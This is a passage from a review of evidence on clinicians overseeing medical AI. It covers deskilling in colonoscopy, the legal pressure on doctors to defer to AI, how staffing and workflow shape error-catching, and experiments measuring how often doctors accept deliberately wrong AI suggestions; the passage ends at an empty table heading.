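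The study did not assign endoscopists to use AI or go without it, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that this heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

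Two of the study's own results add to the doubt. After the AI was introduced, endoscopists using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier unaided rate. Either their skills had declined so far that the AI could not make up the loss, or something else, such as the mix of patients or the pace of work, had lowered detection with and without it. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, so if endoscopists did lose skill, it was mainly in finding less dangerous growths.

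A larger study has since found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Yuichi Mori (who also worked on the earlier study) and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven less experienced endoscopists, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was about the same as at the start.

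For experienced endoscopists, the Norwegian data are hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish one. Their odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12, while the Polish estimate was 0.69. But the Polish measure, unlike the Norwegian one, included adenomas of any size, so a decline confined to the smallest ones could appear only in the Polish results. The Norwegian trial also had no parallel group that never used AI, and some of its less experienced endoscopists did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

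Bainbridge's concern about the next generation is harder to test, because trainees who learn with AI have no earlier skill to lose. The little evidence so far is mildly reassuring. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI scored better on quality measures in their later work, but the study included only six endoscopists.

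Other defenders accept that skills change but dispute that this is necessarily bad. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues called the process "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who leaves some of the polyp-spotting to software can concentrate on inspecting the whole bowel lining. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that staff need when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular practice without it. In response to the letters, the Polish team described its study as hypothesis-generating.

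Both colonoscopy studies measured what doctors do when the AI is off, which matters during a computer failure or a cyberattack. Neither study directly tested the related skill a reviewer needs, which is spotting an error while the AI is running.

### Blame as a reason to defer

Doctors who disagree with an AI system also have to consider how a court would judge the disagreement. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) brought wide attention to an experiment that the radiology researcher Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits, one against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and the other against one who had missed a lung cancer. The researchers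 randomly varied what they told participants about AI.

In the brain-bleed case, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. The share was 56.3% when the account did not mention AI and 50.0% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and those two figures did not differ significantly. In the lung-cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer and the radiologist had disagreed, compared with 63.5% and 65.2% in the other two groups.

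A radiologist who dismisses a true AI flag leaves a record that the software had detected, say, a bleed. Dismissing a false flag earns no credit in court, because no injury follows and nobody sues. Accepting a doubtful flag usually carries little risk for the radiologist, but the patient goes through an extra scan and the worry that comes with it. Bernstein warned of more defensive medicine of this kind. Some of this deference will help patients, since some doubtful flags are right, but it makes reviewers less effective at catching false ones.

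The legal pressure to agree with the AI is much weaker when it raises no flag. In the experiment, a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI also missed was about as likely to lose the lawsuit as one who had worked without AI. Fear of a lawsuit therefore gives clinicians a reason to accept false flags (commission errors), but little reason to trust a missing flag.

Treatment advice can follow or depart from the standard of care, the treatment that most doctors would give. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment with 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeats it in the United States and extends it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants read about a cancer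 patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice.

On a seven-point scale of reasonableness, Americans rated the doctor 5.45 for accepting the AI's recommendation of a standard dose and 4.74 for rejecting it. German physicians gave ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. Part of the gap may have nothing to do with AI, because a doctor who rejected the standard dose also departed from normal practice. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose removes that problem. In the American sample, a standard dose was rated 5.45 when it followed the AI's recommendation and 5.03 when it went against it, and a nonstandard dose was rated 5.16 and 4.74. For both doses, ratings were 0.42 points higher when the doctor agreed with the AI.

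When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, participants judged accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable. A doctor can therefore reject strange advice with little legal risk. Wrong advice that looks ordinary is a harder problem, such as a standard dose for a patient whose kidneys cannot cope with it. A busy reviewer is also least likely to notice this kind of error.

All these experiments measured the opinions of people reading short accounts. None tested whether doctors defer to AI more because they fear a lawsuit, and Bettelheim notes that the courts have set few precedents. Defenders of review can add that accountability also encourages care.

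Hospitals and lawyers can reduce the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. In the brain-bleed case where both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan cut support for the patient from 50.0% to 34.0%. The order of work matters too. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 participants in which the radiologist again overruled a correct flag. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already on display, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it before seeing the result and again afterwards. Reading first would also make the radiologist's check more independent of the AI's, but it takes up the time that the tool was supposed to save.

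Sceptics expect clinicians to take the blame regardless of how well the vendor designed the tool. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins University researchers who found that people consistently hold physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. A vendor that expects clinicians to take the blame has less reason to make errors easy to spot.

*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) describes an American Medical Association framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. In November 2026 the association also called for laws to shield physicians from liability when AI products harm patients, according to *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Such a shield would strengthen doctors' incentive to defer to the AI if it covered them only when they followed it, and weaken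 that incentive if it also covered reasonable disagreement. But any broad shield would remove some of the accountability that defenders of clinician review count on to keep reviewers careful.

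## The case that the organisation of work matters most

Defenders and critics of clinician review mostly argue about whether the person looking at an AI output will spot its mistakes. A third group, many of them patient-safety researchers, thinks that whether anyone stops an error depends less on one person's alertness than on staffing, roles, timing, authority and the service's capacity to act. If the elderly man's head scan was still waiting behind thirty others, for example, adding a second radiologist would have helped him more than making the first one more sceptical.

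### Work as planned and work as done

*Considering human-machine interaction*, University of York guidance on AI in healthcare, calls it a fallacy to assume that automation replaces people, because it changes what they do. In *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, Habli, Sujan and Lawton want clinicians to judge whether an AI-supported task suits their clinical setting, instead of starting from the technology.

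Safety researchers distinguish work as imagined, which is the job as designers, managers and written procedures describe it, from work as done, which is what staff actually do on a given day. The two differ with or without AI. *Bridging the gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done* (Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, 2017) discusses this difference in ordinary care, such as taking a history or giving medicines, which sometimes goes smoothly and sometimes unfolds in ways nobody anticipated.

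The York guidance gives the example of an insulin pump in intensive care that adjusts the dose by itself. Under the formal procedure, a doctor enters an electronic order and the pump starts. In the example, however, a nurse realises that a patient will probably need insulin that nobody has prescribed. The nurse finds the doctor, who gives a verbal order and promises to write it up later. The pump accepts a manual override, then reminds the doctor to complete the order. If it could not start without the electronic order, the nurse would have to wait while the patient's blood sugar rose, or find a way round the software.

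Here the departure from procedure protects the patient, so a hospital that banned all such departures could make care less safe. But informal work also has risks. The nurse may mishear the dose, or the doctor may forget the paperwork and leave the next shift without a written record.

The guidance also includes questions about when the pump should hand control back, to whom, how, and with what information. If a patient's blood sugar doesn't respond to insulin, the pump sounds an alarm, prompts the nurse to take over, and shows its past doses and its forecast. How quickly the nurse can take over depends on how the ward is staffed. A nurse with one patient can come at once, but a nurse with four may be resuscitating somebody else.

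A manufacturer's risk file mostly describes work as the manufacturer imagines it. The manufacturer may count a button for opening scans out of turn as a risk control, but a radiologist who can keep up only by working straight down the list will never press it.

### What a car crash adds

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, braked only after the impact. She had looked away from the road 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and, according to records, her phone was streaming a television show.

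Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, analysed 48 reports on the crash and found problems beyond the operator's own actions. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her. When it registered an emergency, a function meant to reduce false alarms delayed any reaction by a second, and the operator heard no warning until 0.2 seconds before the collision. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The company did not routinely check whether operators were watching the road, and its staff could not halt testing over a safety concern.

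Macrae sorts these weaknesses into five sources of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people know and don't know about the system) and cultural. Two of the patterns he names apply easily to hospitals. A "vigilance dependency" is a function that relies on somebody paying attention from moment to moment. "Supervisory degradation" means an organisation weakens its arrangements for supervising the automation. When Uber removed the second operator, it lost a second person to watch the road and a colleague who might have objected to the other operator watching television. A radiology department that buys a triage tool and then drops its second night radiologist takes a similar risk.

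Macrae calls the framework provisional because it comes from one case. The comparison with hospitals is also limited, because the operator had seconds to react, while several people usually have minutes or hours to notice a missed bleed. In *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, Macrae (2024) applied the framework to healthcare using 40 interviews with people who develop, manage or regulate AI. He added patterns of resilience, meaning ways organisations counter the risks. Such interviews can show what insiders worry about, but not how often each problem injures a patient.

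### Five stages from weakness to harm

Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) give the most detailed recent version of this argument as applied to clinical AI in *From model failure to system harm*. They trace risk through five stages and put a checkpoint, which they call a gate, at each one.

An upstream vulnerability comes first. The developer may have chosen a poor target for the model to predict, trained it on unrepresentative data or changed the software. Alternatively, the hospital's patients may have changed since. One cited algorithm predicted patients' healthcare spending as a stand-in for their need for care, and so systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were.

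At the second stage, the weakness shows up in the AI's behaviour as a wrong classification, an omission, an unstable answer or false confidence. The third stage is the response of people and workflow, in which staff accept, question, delay, ignore or verify the output. At the fourth stage, that response changes testing, treatment, referral, discharge or the use of resources. The fifth stage is harm, which Sebin and Karaman Sebin define more broadly than the ISO standard does, counting delay, unequal access, privacy breaches and any burden on staff heavy enough to degrade care.

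| Stage | Head CT example | Question at the gate | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream vulnerability | The developer trained the tool on few scans from very old patients | Are the target and the data valid? | Developer or data steward; clinical owner |
| AI behaviour | The tool misses the man's bleed | Is the model reliable in this hospital? | Model owner or developer; the hospital |
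| Human and workflow response | Nobody opens the unflagged scan for hours | Can users exercise meaningful oversight? | Workflow owner; human-factors and clinical leaders |
| Decision or system effect | Treatment starts late | Can the service absorb the tool's effects? | Clinical service; operations; quality and safety staff |
| Harm | The man loses his speech | Do incident reports let people learn from the event? | Safety or AI governance team; system owner; developer |

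Real events can skip stages, branch or repeat, and somebody can interrupt them at any point before harm occurs. The authors also attach monitoring indicators to each gate so that a hospital can see which gate is failing.

The fourth gate covers harm from correct outputs, which neither of the other two views addresses. In an invented example, a skin clinic can see 100 referred patients a week and family doctors send it 90. An AI tool that reads photographs of moles then correctly flags another 30 patients a week who meet the referral criteria. The clinic now receives 120 patients a week, so its queue grows by 20 each week. After six months 520 people are waiting, more than five weeks' work, and a patient with a fast-growing melanoma waits among them unless somebody sorts the queue by urgency.

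A clinician who checked each flag would correctly approve all 30. The interception rate is irrelevant here because there is no error to intercept. Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest that managers estimate the extra demand before launch and decide in advance what to do if it exceeds capacity, such as raising the tool's threshold, adding staff, using the tool for fewer patients or withdrawing it. Even with the queue, the tool might do more good than harm if enough of the extra patients have cancers that their doctors would have missed.

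The authors acknowledge that nobody has tested the pathway prospectively. They chose their literature to illustrate the argument, without a systematic search, and they set no numerical limits for acceptable error or delay because those depend on local conditions. They describe the gates as safeguards to be tested and concede that there is little evidence that this kind of governance reduces harm to patients. The mechanisms at each stage are well documented, but nobody has shown that putting controls at all five points protects patients better than spending the same money on, for example, another radiologist.

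### What a reviewer needs from the hospital

Other researchers concentrate on the third stage. In the *Lancet* viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh (2026) calls human-in-the-loop oversight "symbolic reassurance", partly because clinicians' working conditions give them no opportunity to question the software's output. The law professor Nicholson Price argues that the current system relies too heavily on individual clinicians to review each recommendation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

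Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen are less willing to abandon human review. Their 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine* sets out four conditions that make human judgement an effective protection. According to *Comment*, a summary by Duke Health, one of the institutions behind the paper, reviewers must know the system, have enough time to judge its output, have the authority to dispute its advice, and be able to step in when it matters.

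It is easy to confuse a clinician's authority to act with their practical ability to do so. An emergency doctor may be entitled to demand an urgent reading of an unflagged scan, but may be unable to get one at night if the only radiologist is on another call. Conversely, software sometimes lets a junior doctor override a recommendation that only a consultant is allowed to reject.

These conditions resemble those that clinician review assumes, such as time, skill and authority. Unlike many defenders of review, Van de Sande and colleagues make the organisation responsible for them. They want hospitals to build in these conditions from the purchase of a tool until its retirement, rather than rely on individual vigilance. For instance, a purchasing team could ask how long a proper check takes before it signs the contract, when it can still budget for the staff.

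A reviewer needs all four conditions at once, so small gaps in each add up. If each condition holds on 80% of shifts and the gaps are unrelated, all four hold on only 41% of shifts (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). In practice the gaps probably cluster, since a night shift with too few staff also tends to have fewer senior doctors. If all the gaps fell on the same shifts, all four conditions would hold on 80% of shifts, but patients who came in on the other 20% would have none of them.

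Even a reviewer with all four may not act. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight in any high-risk field, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say an overseer needs willingness, which includes tolerance of risk and a sense of responsibility. They also warn that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting outputs quickly. For example, if a manager counts a radiologist's scans per hour, each careful check lowers the count.

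### Checking cases and watching for patterns

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish between kinds of oversight that the phrase "human in the loop" covers. In real-time oversight, someone checks individual outputs and can correct them before harm occurs, as when a radiologist changes an AI-generated report. In systemic oversight, someone reviews results across many cases and changes the tool, the task or the organisation to prevent future harm. They add compliance oversight, in which an officer enforces legal and contractual duties, for instance by requiring the developer to retrain a model.

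One of their worked examples is a tool that looks for bleeding on head CT scans. A radiologist overrides a wrong output, a clinical safety officer reviews the pattern of errors, and a governance committee restricts the tool to certain groups of patients. One person can hold more than one of these roles. A radiologist who corrects a report and then tells the safety officer about it is working at both levels.

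The earlier example shows why a hospital needs both. A radiologist reading 30 unflagged scans a night came across a missed bleed about every six nights, so someone working ten nights a month would see one or two. If a software update doubled the tool's misses, the same radiologist would see three or four, which could easily be bad luck. If ten radiologists pooled their records, they would see the monthly total rise from about 17 to 33, which is hard to put down to chance. As long as someone kept count, even noticing only half the misses would show a rise from about 8 to 17, enough to justify an investigation.

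Watching for patterns would not have saved the elderly man, because the total is available only weeks after his scan. It protects only later patients, and only if clinicians report what they find. Systemic oversight therefore partly depends on the case-by-case checking that sceptics distrust, although a department can also compare the tool's output with final diagnoses.

Staff check some tools' actions only afterwards. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* uses the term "human-on-the-loop" for software that acts without prior review while staff look at selected cases later. A triage tool that re-sorts a reading list by itself works much like this, even if hospital policy puts radiologists in charge.

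### Who is better at the task

In 2026, the diagnosis researchers Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu proposed a variant, a framework with four zones. They argue that a clinician's role in a task should depend on whether the clinician or the AI is more accurate at it, and on whether the two make different errors. This is still an organisational view, because a department would have to assign the role for each task in advance rather than leave it to whoever is on duty.

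To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that on a yes-or-no task the AI is wrong in 5 of 100 cases and the clinician in 15. If the clinician's 15 errors include all 5 of the AI's, the two disagree in 10 cases and the AI is right in all 10, so the result gets worse whenever the clinician overrules it.

If they never make the same error, they disagree in 20 cases, and the clinician is right in 5 of them. A clinician who always overruled the AI would still do more harm than good, correcting those 5 errors but introducing 15 others. But if the department treated each disagreement as a reason to look again, and sent all 20 cases to a second radiologist or ordered another test, it could in principle correct every error.

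Crossing the two questions gives four combinations, shown here with hypothetical clinical tasks.

| More accurate | Errors | Clinical task | Sensible role for the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Mostly different | Judging at the bedside whether a patient is getting worse, while software tracks slow changes in pulse and blood pressure | Decides, and treats the software's warning as a prompt to re-examine the patient |
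| Clinician | Mostly the same | Making a diagnosis when the software sees only the doctor's notes, so that a question the doctor forgot to ask is missing for both | Decides alone, since the software adds little |
| AI | Mostly different | Reading mammograms, where software finds faint cancers and the radiologist recognises an old surgical scar | Reads independently, and sends disagreements to another reader |
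| AI | Mostly the same | Measuring how well the heart pumps from an ultrasound recording, when blurred images mislead both | Checks that the recording is usable and audits samples, but does not routinely adjust the result |

The last row is the most awkward for regulators who expect a person to be able to correct every output. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes supporting evidence that physicians often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impression and accept wrong ones that fit it. Zwaan and colleagues' position is narrower than the Khoslas and Emanuel's proposal to let AI decide alone, because it leaves clinicians in charge wherever they are better or have something to add.

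Putting a task in the right zone takes data that few hospitals have. A hospital must measure the accuracy of its clinicians and the tool on the same patients, and see where their errors overlap. Average accuracy can mislead, because a tool might beat radiologists on head scans overall but do much worse than them on patients with metal clips from earlier surgery. The answer also goes out of date, because any software update could move the task into another zone. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of FDA-approved radiology AI in which 44.9% of devices had received updates.

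Patients may also object if a hospital removes the overseer. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* reports an international survey in which 92.3% of patients thought an endoscopist needed to oversee the AI. They may be wrong about what makes them safer, but the hospital would have to persuade them.

### Hindsight and responsibility

A critic can fairly complain that the organisational view can explain any outcome after the fact. If a radiologist misses a bleed, its proponents can blame understaffing or poor culture, and if another radiologist in the same department catches one, they can credit the department's resilience. Macrae's five sources of risk are broad enough to fit almost any accident, and he drew them from a crash whose outcome he already knew. Uber's test cars had driven that circuit about 50,000 times. Many of the weaknesses he lists must have been present on trips that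 ended without incident, so nobody could use the list alone to predict which trip will go wrong.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin's answer is for hospitals to set thresholds and responses before a tool goes live. If a department writes down that unflagged scans waiting more than an hour will lead to missed bleeds, and that a second radiologist will prevent most of them, events can prove it wrong. Researchers could also test the broader view that the organisation of work matters most by measuring the same radiologists' interception rate on well-staffed and badly staffed nights. If the rate barely changed, or if radiologists within one department differed far more than departments did, individual skill would matter more than the organisation of work.

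Such tests are much rarer than frameworks. A scoping review that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite found 77 frameworks for governing AI in healthcare organisations, many with limited real-world applicability.

This view also makes responsibility harder to assign. If the manufacturer, the purchasing team, whoever set the rota and the radiologist all contributed to an injury, each can blame the others. Clinicians interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* were already unsure whether the clinician, the hospital, the developer or the regulator would be blamed for an AI-influenced injury. Gaube and colleagues found the same problem when they applied their own template to hiring, where two formally appointed overseers might each leave the oversight to the other.

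People who hold this view reply that responsibility can be shared and still be clear. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* makes developers responsible for defining the intended use and validating updates, hospitals for evaluating the tool locally, training staff and monitoring results, and clinicians for interpreting the output for each patient. On this argument, it would be unfair to hold an endoscopist responsible for a fault in training data they cannot inspect.

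This reply works only if the duties are specific. Sebin and Karaman Sebin name accountable parties at every gate, but always at least two, which invites the problem that Gaube and colleagues found. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* sets a stricter requirement, that an institution should identify who reviews AI-mediated decisions, when they do it, what information they have and what they may overturn. It also says patients should be able to find out who is answerable. For the head CT tool, that would mean naming one person as responsible for the limit on how long an unflagged scan may wait.

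## How often clinicians catch wrong AI output

The three views differ first on what share of a tool's mistakes clinicians notice. Researchers have tried to measure that share by showing clinicians wrong AI answers, usually without warning them, and counting how many of those answers they accept. Most of these experiments are vignette studies, in which clinicians judge written or recorded cases and no patient's care depends on the answer.

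Published results range from 12 harmful mistakes in more than 5,000 readings to radiologists getting four out of five cases wrong. The gap is smaller than it looks because the researchers used different denominators.

### Mammograms with planted errors

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the rest. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

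Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category for a mammogram about 80% of the time when the AI suggested the right one. When the AI suggested a wrong category, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among the moderately experienced and 45.5% among the very experienced.

Sceptics have good reason to cite this result, but it has gaps. Every reading came with a suggestion, so it is unclear how many of the 12 mammograms the same radiologists would have graded correctly alone. A wrong grade also doesn't always matter to the patient, since the two lowest grades both return her to routine screening. Hospitals would soon stop using a real tool that was wrong 12 times in 40, but errors that frequent should have made the radiologists suspicious, which makes their deference more striking.

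### Trained doctors and optional advice

Qazi and colleagues used written cases rather than images in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients, with the usual reference sources and optional recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Half the doctors were offered recommendations without errors, and the other half were offered recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six patients.

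Three physicians scored each doctor's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the doctor was in. Doctors given sound AI recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

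Those averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations the second group received were sound. If both groups did equally well on the three sound cases, the second group's leading diagnosis was right in about 62% of the flawed ones, since 62 and 90.5 average roughly 76. The adjusted difference of 18.3 points gives a lower estimate, about 54%. On either estimate, doctors given a wrong recommendation still reached the right leading diagnosis more than half the time, partly because some never looked at the recommendation.

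Both groups had the training, so the trial does not measure the effect of training and cannot prove that training fails. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or many more.

Laura Zwaan and her colleagues, who proposed the four-zone framework for dividing tasks between clinicians and AI, object to the word "automation" in the trial's title. In their view, wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. A confident but mistaken note from a consultant may also mislead a doctor, and nobody would call that automation bias.

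Researchers cannot separate these explanations using this trial, because its only comparison group was doctors who received correct advice from the same AI. They would also need one group that received the same wrong text at the same point, credited to a human colleague, and another that received no advice. The scores below are invented and cover only the flawed cases.

| Group | What the doctors see | Score |
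|---|---|---|
| Right AI advice | Correct text, credited to AI | 90% |
| No advice | The usual references only | 80% |
| Wrong advice from a colleague | Mistaken text, credited to a human specialist | 70% |
| Wrong AI advice | The same mistaken text, credited to AI | 60% |

With these figures, a trial with only the first and last groups would show a 30-point gap. Ten of those points arise because doctors in the last group received no help, ten because mistaken advice does harm whoever gives it, and only ten because the advice came from a machine. If the two wrong-advice groups scored the same, Zwaan and her colleagues would be right.

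The researchers stated beforehand, in the trial's public registry entry, *Trust or Verify* (Akhtar, 2025), that larger gaps in scores would indicate stronger automation bias. Registration stops a team from choosing its interpretation after seeing the data, but it can't make up for a missing comparison group.

Whether doctors defer to AI in particular or to any fluent and confident text matters mostly for choosing remedies, since a patient who gets the wrong treatment is no better off either way. If doctors defer to any such text, warning them specifically about AI will achieve less than teaching them to commit to a diagnosis of their own. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested one remedy, a behavioural nudge, on 72 AI-trained physicians.

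### Two measures of reliance

Doctors should change their minds when the AI is right and they are wrong, and keep their own answers when they are right and the AI is wrong. An average score doesn't show how often they do each. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

CORA is a system that answers questions by looking up passages in dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and cites the passages it used. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they answered alone, saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their original choice. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong. Across 736 decisions, the physicians'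 accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with CORA.

Sorting the decisions by who was right at the start gives four groups. The published counts are enough to fill in all of them.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Right advice corrected 110 of the 171 errors physicians had made on their own, or 64% (second row). When wrong advice contradicted a right answer, physicians kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases, or 65% (third row). Chanda and colleagues call these rates relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, following an earlier framework. Ideally both would be 100%. Someone who accepted all the AI's advice would score 100% on the first and zero on the second, and someone who ignored it would do the reverse.

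These physicians told good advice from bad better than chance, and the benefit was large. They corrected 110 errors and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Bad advice did not cause six of those 23 changes, because CORA had agreed with the physician's first answer. But CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer. That fits the argument that a reviewer who is less accurate than the tool can make its results worse.

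The last row shows 44 decisions in which both the physician and CORA were wrong at the start, and none of them ended right. Including these, CORA gave 92 wrong answers, and physicians ended up right on 31 of them (34%). The 65% figure for right answers kept makes clinicians look almost twice as protective because it counts only decisions in which the physician was right at the start.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

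Physicians kept their own right answer much more often when they judged that none of the passages CORA cited supported its wrong answer. They did so in 23 of 25 of these decisions (92%), compared with 8 of 23 (35%) when they judged that at least one passage supported it.

When CORA was right, they corrected 93 of 121 errors (77%) if they thought a citation supported its advice, and 17 of 50 (34%) if they thought none did.

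This is a problem for the argument that clinicians can check an AI if it displays its reasons. The FDA's independent-review test relies on a similar argument. These physicians did look at the basis for the answer, but a cited passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing that the answer is correct. Chanda and colleagues suggest that such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes an answer look checkable.

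It was nevertheless reasonable for physicians to defer to CORA when they saw support in its citations. Among disagreements in which either the physician or CORA was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 (84%) where the physician saw support and in 50 of 75 (67%) where the physician saw none. So the physicians who abandoned right answers were following a cue that was usually reliable, and those who dismissed unsupported answers were often dismissing good advice. Simply telling physicians to trust citations less would not have improved their results overall.

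The drop from 92% to 35% comes from 48 decisions, and the confidence intervals are wide (79% to 100%, and 17% to 53%). The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random, so physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that varies the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citation separately, which would show whether citation quality itself affects switching.

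### Low rates in pathology

Two recent studies of pathologists report much smaller numbers. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. The experts first made their estimates alone and then, at least two weeks later, with predictions from a working AI model that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

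The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for one common kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of 560 AI-supported assessments (about 7%), an expert whose unaided estimate was right followed the AI to the wrong side, and in 29 others an expert followed it from the wrong side to the right one. Although the AI misled experts more often than it corrected them on this measure, their estimates were closer to the truth on average with its help.

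Time pressure did not make these reversals more common. There were 19 in 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 in 280 without it. But the reversed estimates missed the true percentage by more with the countdown, by an average of 27.8 points compared with 19.4. Experts also moved further towards the AI's figure under time pressure. With only 19 reversals in each group, the difference in error size is suggestive at best.

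The smallest figure comes from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without an AI model called PulmoFoundation, four weeks apart and in randomised order. Their accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it. In 12 of the 5,264 pairs of readings (0.2%), a pathologist who had been right alone adopted a wrong AI diagnosis.

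Neither percentage is a good measure of how well pathologists catch errors, because most of the outputs in the denominator were correct and gave them no error to catch. PulmoFoundation was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 readings. The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one in 93 of those 120 and was correct in 26 (22%).

Correcting the 7% in the same way would require the number of predictions that fell on the wrong side of the threshold. Rosbach and colleagues do not give that number, but rough limits are possible. Each of the 28 experts saw each of the 20 images once with the AI, so 38 reversals require at least two images with wrong predictions, or 56 assessments. If there were only two, experts abandoned a right answer in 68% of the assessments where the prediction was wrong. If there were ten, they did so in 14%, which is also compatible with the published 7%.

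### The results as a share of wrong outputs

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 Swedish doctors and medical students. Participants had 30 seconds to classify each eardrum as normal, acutely infected or filled with fluid. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI. One of the researchers had made up the probabilities, which pointed to the wrong diagnosis for three photographs.

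Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. On the three misleading photographs it fell from 41% to 25%.

| Experiment | Wrong outputs | Right without AI on those cases | Right despite the wrong output | Right answers kept | Own errors corrected by right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
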